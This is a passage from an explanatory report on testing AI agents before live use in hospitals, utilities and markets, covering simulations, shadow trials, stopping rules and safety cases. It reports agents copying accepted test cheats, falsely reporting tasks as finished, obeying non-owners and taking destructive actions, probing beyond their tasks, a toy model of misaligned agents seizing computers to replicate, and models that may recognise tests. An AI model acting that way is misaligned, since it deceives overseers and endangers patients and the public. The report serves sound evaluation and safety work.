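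The difference between models was just as large. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But most of Vaid's comparisons used 14 problems with six attempts at each. If the Claude trials were arranged that way and the correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 24 independent trials and would rule out only cheating rates above about 12%. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company should therefore test the model it plans to use in its own setting, rather than choose a supplier based on one experiment.

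### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000.

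No program could both treat nearly all the sepsis cases and keep costs low. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams built on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A hospital could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even of the same team on a different task.

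Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The explanation is plausible, but the behaviours were identified from transcripts by another model, which was given each run's result beforehand. Although it had to quote evidence, it may have reported neglect more readily in the runs that went badly. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

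The table shows how much several changes improved the team's sepsis detection on average.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, which could be due to chance |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One coder in charge of the whole system's safety | 26 |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 32 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The safety lead could change any part of the program to fix problems it found. Combining a safety lead with a written specification also worked best when Claude Opus 4.1 teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

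A higher safety score did not necessarily mean a better program, since one that treated everybody would have scored 100%. The written specification seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. In a real hospital, unnecessary treatment can also hurt patients, so an experiment there would have to count harm from both missed and unnecessary treatment.

### Competing for capacity and customers

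In Mori and Johnson's experiments, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a supply that could serve only one or two of them. They could not communicate, but they saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%, because at least three of four coins come up heads in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes.

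This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. The 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' assigned personalities, so the difference between large and small models may have another cause. In groups of three with one unit, agents told to be cautious overloaded the supply 25% of the time, compared with 89% for those told to be optimistic. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old.

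The scoring rule also discouraged restraint. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there were enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed out during an overload. Otherwise it lost a point. Suppose two units are available and three of four agents request one each. If one of the three stays out instead, the overload ends, but that agent still loses a point because it stayed out when there was no overload. A real pumping station would not face this penalty.

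The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. If overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent tests of large models in a behavioural group that averaged 20.6%. The study is still a useful warning against letting similar agents guess what the others will do, but a utility can avoid this by assigning turns. In the *Worse Together* experiments described earlier, separate agents also did better when they could exchange messages.

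In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. Because the researchers invented all the customers and businesses, they could compare each purchase with the best available one.

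Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Their results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, giving fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. Suppose, for example, that ten equally good sellers reply and the first is ten times as likely to win as any other. It would get 53% of the orders instead of 10%. Sellers would have good reason to spend money on replying faster instead of improving their service. If agents bought emergency power in the same way, a cheaper generator might lose business because it replied later, though nobody has shown that current models would do this on a grid.

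### Two weeks in a live setting

Controlled experiments can miss failures that their designers did not imagine. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, unrestricted command-line access and access to a live chat server. For two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to cause trouble.

The study describes agents that obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their systems. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not, so a second agent relying on the report would have started from false information. The researchers recorded ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour.

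*Agents of Chaos* was exploratory and mixed friendly and hostile use, so an organisation can't use it to estimate how often these failures will occur. It is most useful as a source of test scenarios. A hospital could put the false report of completion into a simulated handover between two agents and measure how often the second agent checks whether the task was done.

### A population threshold in theory

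In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider a more extreme danger, in which misaligned agents break into computers and use them to run more agents. Their mathematical model shows how 16 agents could fail to sustain themselves while a larger group of the same agents keeps growing.

In each period, the agents make one joint attempt to gain computing power. If *N* agents succeed with probability *p*(*N*), the group gains κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile it loses a fraction μ because defenders shut agents down or their resources run out. The average change in one period is

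*N* × [κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

The group therefore grows on average when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. If agents worked separately, each would have the same chance of success however many there were, and size would not matter. Crawley and Tanaka assume instead that working together reduces the chance of failure as the group grows:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁₆) × (*N*/16)^(−β)

Here *p*₁₆ is the success rate measured with 16 agents, and β is how much a group gains from extra members. In their example, *p*₁₆ is 10%, β is 0.035 and the group needs a 20% success rate to sustain itself. The table adds the assumptions that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

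| Agents | Chance of success | Average number gained | Number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 221 | 200 |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking group and could wrongly conclude that 1,000 would shrink as well.

The threshold follows from the assumptions, but its position depends heavily on β. Halving β would raise the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400. Tests of small groups might not show which value is right. With eight agents, the expected success rate would be 7.8% for the larger β and 8.9% for the smaller one, and telling these apart would take thousands of trials.

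Averages can also be misleading when growth comes in bursts. With the numbers in the table, 1,000 agents would grow to 1,800 after a successful attempt and shrink to 800 after a failed one. If the success rate stayed near 22%, the most likely result of ten attempts would be two successes, leaving about 540 agents. The average would rise only because a few groups grew enormously. This growth could still be disastrous, but an experiment with only a few runs would probably miss it.

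Real defenders might find a large group more easily than a small one, which would raise the threshold or remove it. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their model is a toy theory and does not show that any current group is near a threshold. They cite experiments in which success on software tasks rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024, but those agents were not trying to create more agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. That gap is a good reason to follow Crawley and Tanaka's advice to test larger groups in controlled environments before deploying them, though it is not evidence of how likely a takeover is.

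### From artificial tasks to hospitals, markets and grids

The mechanisms in these experiments probably carry over better than the percentages. A maintenance log can list a skipped inspection as complete, much as Vaid's record labelled a cheat accepted, so agents at other stations might learn to skip inspections too. But Vaid's agents could pass the visible tests only by cheating, whereas a maintenance agent can usually do the inspection. A utility should therefore expect a cheating rate below 94%, except where its targets are impossible to meet.

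The sepsis and news tasks were both software projects with the same team structure, yet one model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Results that change that much between two programming tasks cannot provide a failure rate for agents that manage hospital beds or power lines.

Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2025 report that organisations multiply a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, choosing a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of 5, an organisation would plan for a 5% failure rate if a group failed in 1% of simulated runs. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody yet has the data to say whether 5 or 500 is right. The method also gives no protection when the simulation shows no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero. Testers could instead apply the factor to the highest failure rate they have not ruled out.

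Each sector still lacks experiments that resemble its own work:

| Sector | Closest experiments so far | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Power and water | A few agents sharing an abstract supply | Many owners' agents responding to the same price or forecast on a realistic network |
| Healthcare | Agents writing a sepsis program | Agents for triage, tests and prescriptions passing the same patient between them |
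| Finance | Small groups of pricing or trading agents | Different firms' actual agents in one simulated market under stress |
| Environment | Agents sharing GovSim's lake, where they can see the stock | Agents sharing a river or fishery for years with inaccurate surveys |

The healthcare experiment should include omissions, such as a blood test that no agent orders because each assumes another has. It should also compare the agents with a human team handling the same cases. The funding call led by Google DeepMind and its partners could pay for some of this work.

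An experiment on the power grid could start with existing tools. Xia's simulated network has 26 solar power systems, but a single agent proposed the changes. Researchers could give each system its own agent, send every agent the same faulty forecast, and compare the resulting voltage with the voltage when one agent controls all 26 systems.

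## Supervised trials in live services

Simulations and group experiments cannot settle how an agent will behave among real customers, staff and equipment. The organisation deploying it can find out by letting it first watch a live service, then advise, then act with gradually wider authority. Some hospital AI systems have scored much worse on live data than on past records, and their developers learned this before anyone relied on the output. The later steps depend on people noticing the agent's errors. In a study of Kenyan clinics, more than half of an AI tool's harmful recommendations ended up in the patient's final record.

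### Five steps from watching to acting

| Step | What it reveals | What it hides | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the agent decides on live data, but nobody carries out its decisions | Missing data, broken connections, disagreements with staff | How people, equipment and other agents would react | Almost nobody, though staff may never see a correct warning |
| Advice only: staff see the output and decide | Whether staff use the advice and whether it helps | What the agent would do alone | People whose doctor or operator follows bad advice |
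| Action after approval | How long checking takes, and whether approved commands work | Errors that reviewers miss | The same people, and reviewers who may take the blame |
| Action within tight limits | The effects of unreviewed actions, and how quickly staff notice errors | Behaviour outside the limits, and rare failures | Customers or patients at the trial sites |
| Wider authority | Interactions between sites, and growing dependence | Failures too rare to have happened yet | Everyone the service reaches |

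Utah's prescription pilot starts at the third step, and the UK's AI Live Testing helps firms plan such trials. Not every service should go through all five steps. In *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) argue that more automation is not always better and that permanent human review may be right for many uses.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, says shadow running reveals corrections that employees make without recording them. At a pumping station, for example, an operator may know that one gauge reads 2 metres too high and allow for it every night. An agent running in shadow would treat the reading as correct, and the difference between its decisions and the operator's would expose the fault.

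Long tasks are harder than single decisions to test in shadow mode, where software blocks the agent's commands. If the agent tries to lower a pump's pressure from 60 metres of head to 57, the next reading still shows 60. The agent may send the command again, report a broken pump or work out that it is in a test. Testers can reset the agent after each decision, but then they never see how it handles the consequences of its actions. They also can't learn how the agent at the next station would have responded to lower pressure, because the pressure never fell.

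*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends that an agent's first real actions be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Setting the pump between 57 and 60 metres qualifies, because it happens every night, an operator can undo it in minutes and a gauge shows the result. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) advises breaking results down by type of task, since a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. For example, an agent that handled 980 ordinary nights perfectly but failed on 10 of 20 nights with an open hydrant would still be right 99% of the time.

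Once staff act on an agent's output, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. An agent might warn about 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without help. In a shadow trial, where no one acts on the warnings, 40% of them turn out to be right. If nurses respond and keep 20 of those 40 patients from getting worse, only 20% of the same warnings appear to be right. Poursoltan and colleagues caution that such a drop may mean the warnings are working.

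### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospital researchers call shadow running a silent trial. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a system that searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. Six specialised agents work out whether a side effect is present, how severe it is and whether the doctor blamed the treatment.

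In a first test on 263 past notes that experts had labelled, the system scored 0.92 on F1 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines the share of cases a system finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and a perfect score is 1. The system then ran silently for three months in 2025 and processed 884 new notes. Its F1 score for current side effects was 0.72, and its severity grades matched human review in 62% of notes.

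Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, so the true drop may be smaller than it looks. A hospital deciding whether to use the system should still give much more weight to the live score.

*The silent trial*, an earlier study, found a more severe problem in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which patients had a blocked kidney. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with a blockage above one without, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found and corrected the causes before the model could affect anyone's care. They counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but that decision also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. Shadow running often has this weakness because it is easiest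 to compare an agent with what people did, and those people may have been wrong.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores. Far fewer checked the output against what was happening in the clinic, and there was relatively little discussion of how staff would work with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist, though a project led by Melissa McCradden is developing some. McCradden would like the trials to become mandatory.

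### Bringing in one site after another

A silent trial can't show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the output. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers introduce a system at one site after another in random order and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes such a trial in four children's emergency departments. The departments are part of Children's Hospital Colorado, according to CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025). The software predicted which children were likely to go into septic shock, a life-threatening failure of circulation caused by infection, so that doctors could treat them first.

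The trial ran for five ten-week periods. In the usual schedule for four sites and five periods, no site has the software in the first period, and one more starts using it in each later period. The comparison depends on the sites still waiting. Suppose serious complications at the first department rose from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients after it got the software. The software would look harmful if that were the only department measured, but if complications rose from 10 to 15 per 1,000 at the waiting departments over the same weeks, perhaps because of a bad winter, it may have prevented three per 1,000.

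The Colorado software does not seem to have helped much. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that the trial found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers a warning tool that the American hospital group introduced at one hospital and then at ten more. Comparing deaths before and after the rollout gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall in deaths.

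Even a large randomised trial can miss small effects on rare outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where only some clinicians had advice from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the advice was unsafe. Detecting modest effects on deaths or hospital admissions in primary care might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

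A water company could bring its 12 pumping stations into a trial in the same way. If trouble began only after the sixth station joined, the agents might be interfering with one another. However, stations on the same main affect each other's pressure, so the stations still waiting to join would not be a reliable comparison. The company would do better to bring in whole districts with separate pipes.

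### When to continue and when to stop

The company should decide before the trial which results will widen the agent's authority and which will end the trial. Otherwise, managers who want the agent to succeed can keep asking to extend the trial. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, provides a stopping rule that the company can apply after each of the agent's decisions.

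The company might call an error rate of 1 in 1,000 acceptable and 5 in 1,000 unacceptable, and allow a 5% risk of stopping an acceptable agent and a 5% risk of promoting an unacceptable one. It then keeps a running ratio of how much likelier the results would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. After *e* errors and *c* correct decisions, the ratio is

5ᵉ × (0.995/0.999)ᶜ

Each error multiplies the ratio by 5, and each correct decision reduces it by about 0.4%. The trial stops if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. The agent moves to the next step if the ratio falls to 1/19.

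| Errors so far | Stop if the latest error came after this many correct decisions or fewer | Move on after this many correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 734 |
| 1 | | 1,136 |
| 2 | 68 | 1,537 |
| 3 | 469 | 1,938 |

An agent that makes no errors can move on after 734 decisions, and each error adds about 401 decisions to that requirement. The trial stops if the agent makes two errors in roughly its first 68 decisions. A single error is not alarming, because an agent with exactly the acceptable error rate has only a 48% chance of making no errors in its first 734 decisions.

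This test suits small errors that someone can correct. At the "acceptable" rate, a fleet making 10 million decisions a day would make 10,000 errors a day. Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes far more evidence, as the rule of three implies, so any error that could have killed someone should stop the trial, whatever the ratio.

A station that changes its pump setting once a night would take two years to reach 734 decisions. Twelve stations would take about two months, but those decisions would be weaker evidence than the formula implies because the stations have the same weather and use the same model. A two-month trial in spring would also provide little evidence about how the model handles frozen pipes.

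### Whether reviewers catch errors

The test counts only the errors that reviewers notice. If they miss half, an agent with the unacceptable error rate of 5 in 1,000 will appear to make 2.5 errors in 1,000, and it will pass about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

It may not be unusual for human supervisors to miss half of an AI system's mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians received AI advice. A panel of doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinicians' own notes in 118 cases, so it may have done more good than harm as an adviser. But the results don't support relying on busy clinicians to catch its mistakes.

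Reviewers can also reject too many of an AI's suggestions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes one in which AI found many more possible missing diagnoses than standard practice did. Clinicians accepted few of the alerts, and the quality of care did not significantly improve.

An approval rate is therefore weak evidence on its own. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians barely edit an AI's draft, the draft may be good or the clinicians may not be reading it closely. They cite a study in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between AI and staff over hospital quality data. An independent expert should therefore settle a sample of the disagreements between agent and reviewer, and check some cases where they agreed.

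Agreement between reviewers can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff assess notes with and without their system's help. With help, the staff's median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and they more often got every detail right. Their agreement on current severity grades rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the accuracy of their severity grades overall did not clearly improve. Some of the extra agreement may have come from people accepting the same wrong suggestion.

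The company could test reviewers more directly by planting 50 proposals it knows are wrong in the approval queue, and blocking them from reaching the pump even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 40, their catch rate is about 80%. If they have also caught eight of the agent's own errors, the agent has probably made about ten in total. The planted errors need to resemble the real ones, so in a clinic they should include missing blood tests as well as wrong doses.

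Planted errors must also be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. But if one proposal in 500 contains a planted error, a trial needs 25,000 proposals to include 50 errors. A small trial may have to plant errors more often and treat the result as the best its reviewers can do.

A reviewer can properly check only a limited number of proposals in a shift. If an agent makes 300 proposals in eight hours and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. The company should record how long each approval takes and plan for the number of proposals expected after the trial, not just during it.

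### Following agents as epidemiologists follow patients

A stopping rule treats every decision alike, but an agent's habits may change as it works. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, November 2026) proposed studying this with a cohort study, the method that linked smoking to disease. Researchers enrol a defined group of agents, give them the same work, record each agent's choices, and see which habits come before bad outcomes. They measure an agent's age in completed tasks.

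Jiang and Colditz's first study followed 200 agents built on nine models through 18 data-analysis tasks each. Each agent had information identifying the files it needed in its folder. The researchers call opening an unnecessary file "curiosity". They use "probing" for other actions that go beyond the task, such as searching outside the folder or trying blocked actions. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%.

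After adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were about twice as high if the agent had already been curious during that task. For example, a 10% chance of probing would become about 18%. The true odds ratio could plausibly be from 1.08 to 3.55. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the remaining 12, but probing stayed about as common, so waiting for the agents to become less curious would not have reduced probing.

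The second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks and found that 30% of their answers were wrong or missing. Agents that had more often checked the data before choosing a method made somewhat fewer errors on their next task. If checking caused the difference, about 7% of the errors would have been avoided if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, with a plausible range of zero to 14%. Agents checked the data in 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68% of the last ten. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, so a trial of one copy may not represent the rest.

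Both studies took place in a test environment, and Jiang and Colditz say the results do not show how deployed agents behave. The link between curiosity and probing may also have another cause, such as a confusing error message that leads an agent to open extra files and then search outside the folder. In that case, hiding the extra files would not prevent the search. Researchers could test this by hiding the files from a random half of the agents and checking whether probing falls.

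The method could still improve live trials. A company that enrols every agent from its first decision knows how much work each has done, so it can calculate error rates, which it can't do from incident reports alone. It should also count agents it switched off for misbehaving, because leaving them out would make the fleet look safer than it was.

### Retesting after an update

If the system in the 50-week Colorado trial had been updated every ten weeks, as OpenAI did with the model behind ChatGPT, it would have gone through about five versions. The last department to join would have tested a different system from the first. Other trials take longer to report. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a stepped trial in four Korean hospitals, began recruiting in April 2025 and expects to submit its first results for publication in 2027.

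*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to allow model updates during a trial, under the trial's own rules and with continuous monitoring. This is more realistic than freezing the model for years, but it works only if researchers record which version made each decision. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, studies of AI that reads eye images generally reported the model version poorly.

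The company can run a new version in shadow on the same cases as the old one, while only the old one acts. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, only the old version is right in ten and only the new version is right in two. If the versions were equally good, a split of those 12 cases at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the company should investigate before it switches. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that agents also vary from run to run. Running the old version twice on the same cases would show how many differences to expect without any update.

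A new model should restart the sequential test with a ratio of 1. Other changes can also make earlier evidence unreliable. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if it takes more unsupported actions or if the coverage of its monitoring data changes. The water company might therefore return its agent to shadow mode when several gauges go offline, even if the model hasn't changed.

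### Consent, incident reports and manual operation

Patients can often refuse to take part in a trial. In a stepped trial of AI note-taking at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics, patients consented to the tool during routine care and clinicians consented to the research, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent trials complicate informed consent, since the software may produce information that doctors could have used. One remedy is to let a clinician outside the trial see the most urgent warnings, though this makes the trial slightly less silent.

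Households can't opt out of a water-pressure trial. Instead of asking each one for consent, the water company could seek approval from a regulator or elected council, tell residents the dates and give them a number to call. It should also accept less risk than it would in a trial that people could leave. Before the trial begins, the company should identify any residents who depend more on the supply, such as those who have dialysis at home.

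Residents may notice a failure that no gauge records, so the company should log their calls alongside staff reports. The log should include near misses, such as a bad setting that an operator stopped in time. It should also record how many decisions the agent has made, because five incidents in 1,000 decisions are much worse than five in 50,000. Someone who is not responsible for the agent's success should decide which reports count as errors, because that judgment determines whether the trial continues.

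Returning to manual operation can soon become impractical. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* studied radiotherapy departments in English hospitals that had introduced software between 2020 and 2024 to outline organs on scans before treatment. The researchers could not feasibly return those departments to manual outlining for a comparison. Several departments also had to change tools when a supplier left the market, so an organisation may need its manual methods even if the agent never fails.

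*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after testing rollback and monitoring. At the pumping station, the company could rehearse a rollback by switching off the agent without warning and timing how long the night crew takes to restore a safe setting by hand. If the hill's storage tank holds three hours of water and the crew needs four hours, the agent should not get wider authority. The company could also run the station manually every fourth week throughout the trial to keep the crew in practice and regularly compare manual results with the agent's.

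## Turning evidence into a safety case

A utility that has tested an agent in a simulator, run it in shadow mode and supervised a live trial still has to decide whether the results justify using it. A safety case is the written argument that connects the results to that decision, and it includes the doubts that could overturn it. In the example below, for an agent that adjusts solar exports, the argument is weakest where it relies on the utility's own wiring records. Outside reviewers who examined an AI company's safety argument in October 2026 agreed with its conclusion but found its evidence far from adequate on a central point. European law will not require comparable evidence for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

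### Claims, evidence and doubts

In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After the inquiry, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have similar requirements.

A safety case starts with a testable claim about a stated use, such as "the agent will keep the voltage on this feeder below this limit." "The agent is safe" is too vague to test. Smaller claims support the main one and together should be enough to establish it. Each smaller claim rests on evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree.

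The case also needs a record of doubts, which specialists call defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished three kinds. Suppose a utility claims that voltage stayed within its limit during a trial and offers meter readings as evidence. A customer's burnt-out appliance would count against the claim itself. A broken meter would make the evidence unreliable. If the meters worked but were all in the wrong places, the readings would be accurate but wouldn't support the claim. Each doubt stays in the record, either answered or marked as open.

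### Methods from York and a standard for driverless vehicles

Researchers at the University of York have published two step-by-step methods for building such arguments. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component, such as a model that forecasts demand on a local grid. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the wider system.
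2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum forecasting error.
3. Show that the training data is suitable.
4. Show that the developers trained the model appropriately.
5. Test it on data it has not seen.
6. Check that it still works once installed.

SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system in its environment. Its eight stages begin with identifying where the system will operate and which situations there could be hazardous. A later stage covers what happens when the system is outside the conditions its designers planned for, such as when a flood hits a power grid managed by an AI agent.

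AMLAS is a poor fit for an agent built on a rented language model. The utility has no access to the training data and did not train the model, so it can provide little evidence for the third and fourth stages. It has to rely more on tests and on controls outside the model.

UL 4600, a standard first published in the United States in 2020, requires developers of driverless vehicles to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. It contains long lists of hazards and topics, but sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate. Developers must also track measures that show whether their claims still hold in use. If a company claimed that its cars recognise closed construction areas, each time a car drove into one, as Waymo's did on Highway 101, would count against the claim.

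### A fragment for a solar-export agent

Suppose a utility wants an agent to adjust the cap on how much power each solar installation on a feeder may export. Each command changes one installation's cap by at most 50 kilowatts, and the agent may send one command every 15 minutes. The safety case's main claim is that fewer than one command in 10,000 from this version of the agent will push any customer's voltage on this feeder above 1.050 times its intended value.

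The results in the table are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes an unsafe change less than once in 1,000 commands | No unsafe proposals in 3,000 varied simulated cases | It may behave differently outside a test | Partial: its choices in shadow running were similar |
| A separate check, using meters that the solar systems cannot alter, misses fewer than one unsafe change in 100 | It blocked all 300 unsafe commands that testers sent | An attacker may tailor false data to the check | Partial: the check ignores the solar systems' own reports |
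| The agent cannot exceed its authority | The control system refused 40 forbidden commands sent with the agent's credentials | An update may widen its permissions | Engineers repeat the test after every update |
| Operators can restore the old cap within ten minutes of an alarm | The slowest of 20 unannounced rehearsals took eight minutes | A storm may cut the control link | A raised cap lapses after 15 minutes unless renewed |
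| **Weakest claim:** the records show which of the three live wires each solar system and meter is on | None yet | Old records may be wrong | Open |

If the first two claims are true and the agent and the check fail independently, an unsafe change gets through less than once in 100,000 commands, a tenth of the rate the main claim allows. Restricted authority and manual fallback limit the damage from a breach but do not make one less likely. If 50 kilowatts raises the voltage by about 0.005, one bad command can raise it to no more than about 1.055, and operators can reverse that command before the next one.

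The independence depends on the last row, because the agent and the check both use the wiring records. Suppose the records are wrong for 1% of solar systems, and that for those systems one command in ten is unsafe. If the check misses 12% of these, as Xia's improved check did when solar systems were on the wrong phase, the wrong records alone let through

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.00012

or 1.2 unsafe changes per 10,000 commands. The main claim is then false, even though nobody has found a fault in the agent.

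The claim holds only if less than about 0.75% of the records are wrong. More tests of the language model would not help establish this, but checking the records would take little work. A crew could inspect every solar system on one feeder in a few days. For a whole region, a random sample of 400 records with no errors would be enough under the rule of three.

The utility also needs records that let it reconstruct a bad command. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs, traceable tool use and version-controlled policies. The paper surveys agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds similar gaps in all four, including limited use of runtime monitoring and no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness.

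### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

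Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests the rating on eight claims about catastrophes, especially those that begin with the company's internal use of its models. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support that one, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only a judgement that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

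Several pieces of moderate evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a model initially has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model would pass each of three checks half the time, while a sound one would always pass. If the checks are independent, passing all three reduces the chance of misalignment to about 3%. If a misaligned model that passes one check passes them all, perhaps because it recognises tests, the chance falls only to 11%. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

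The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

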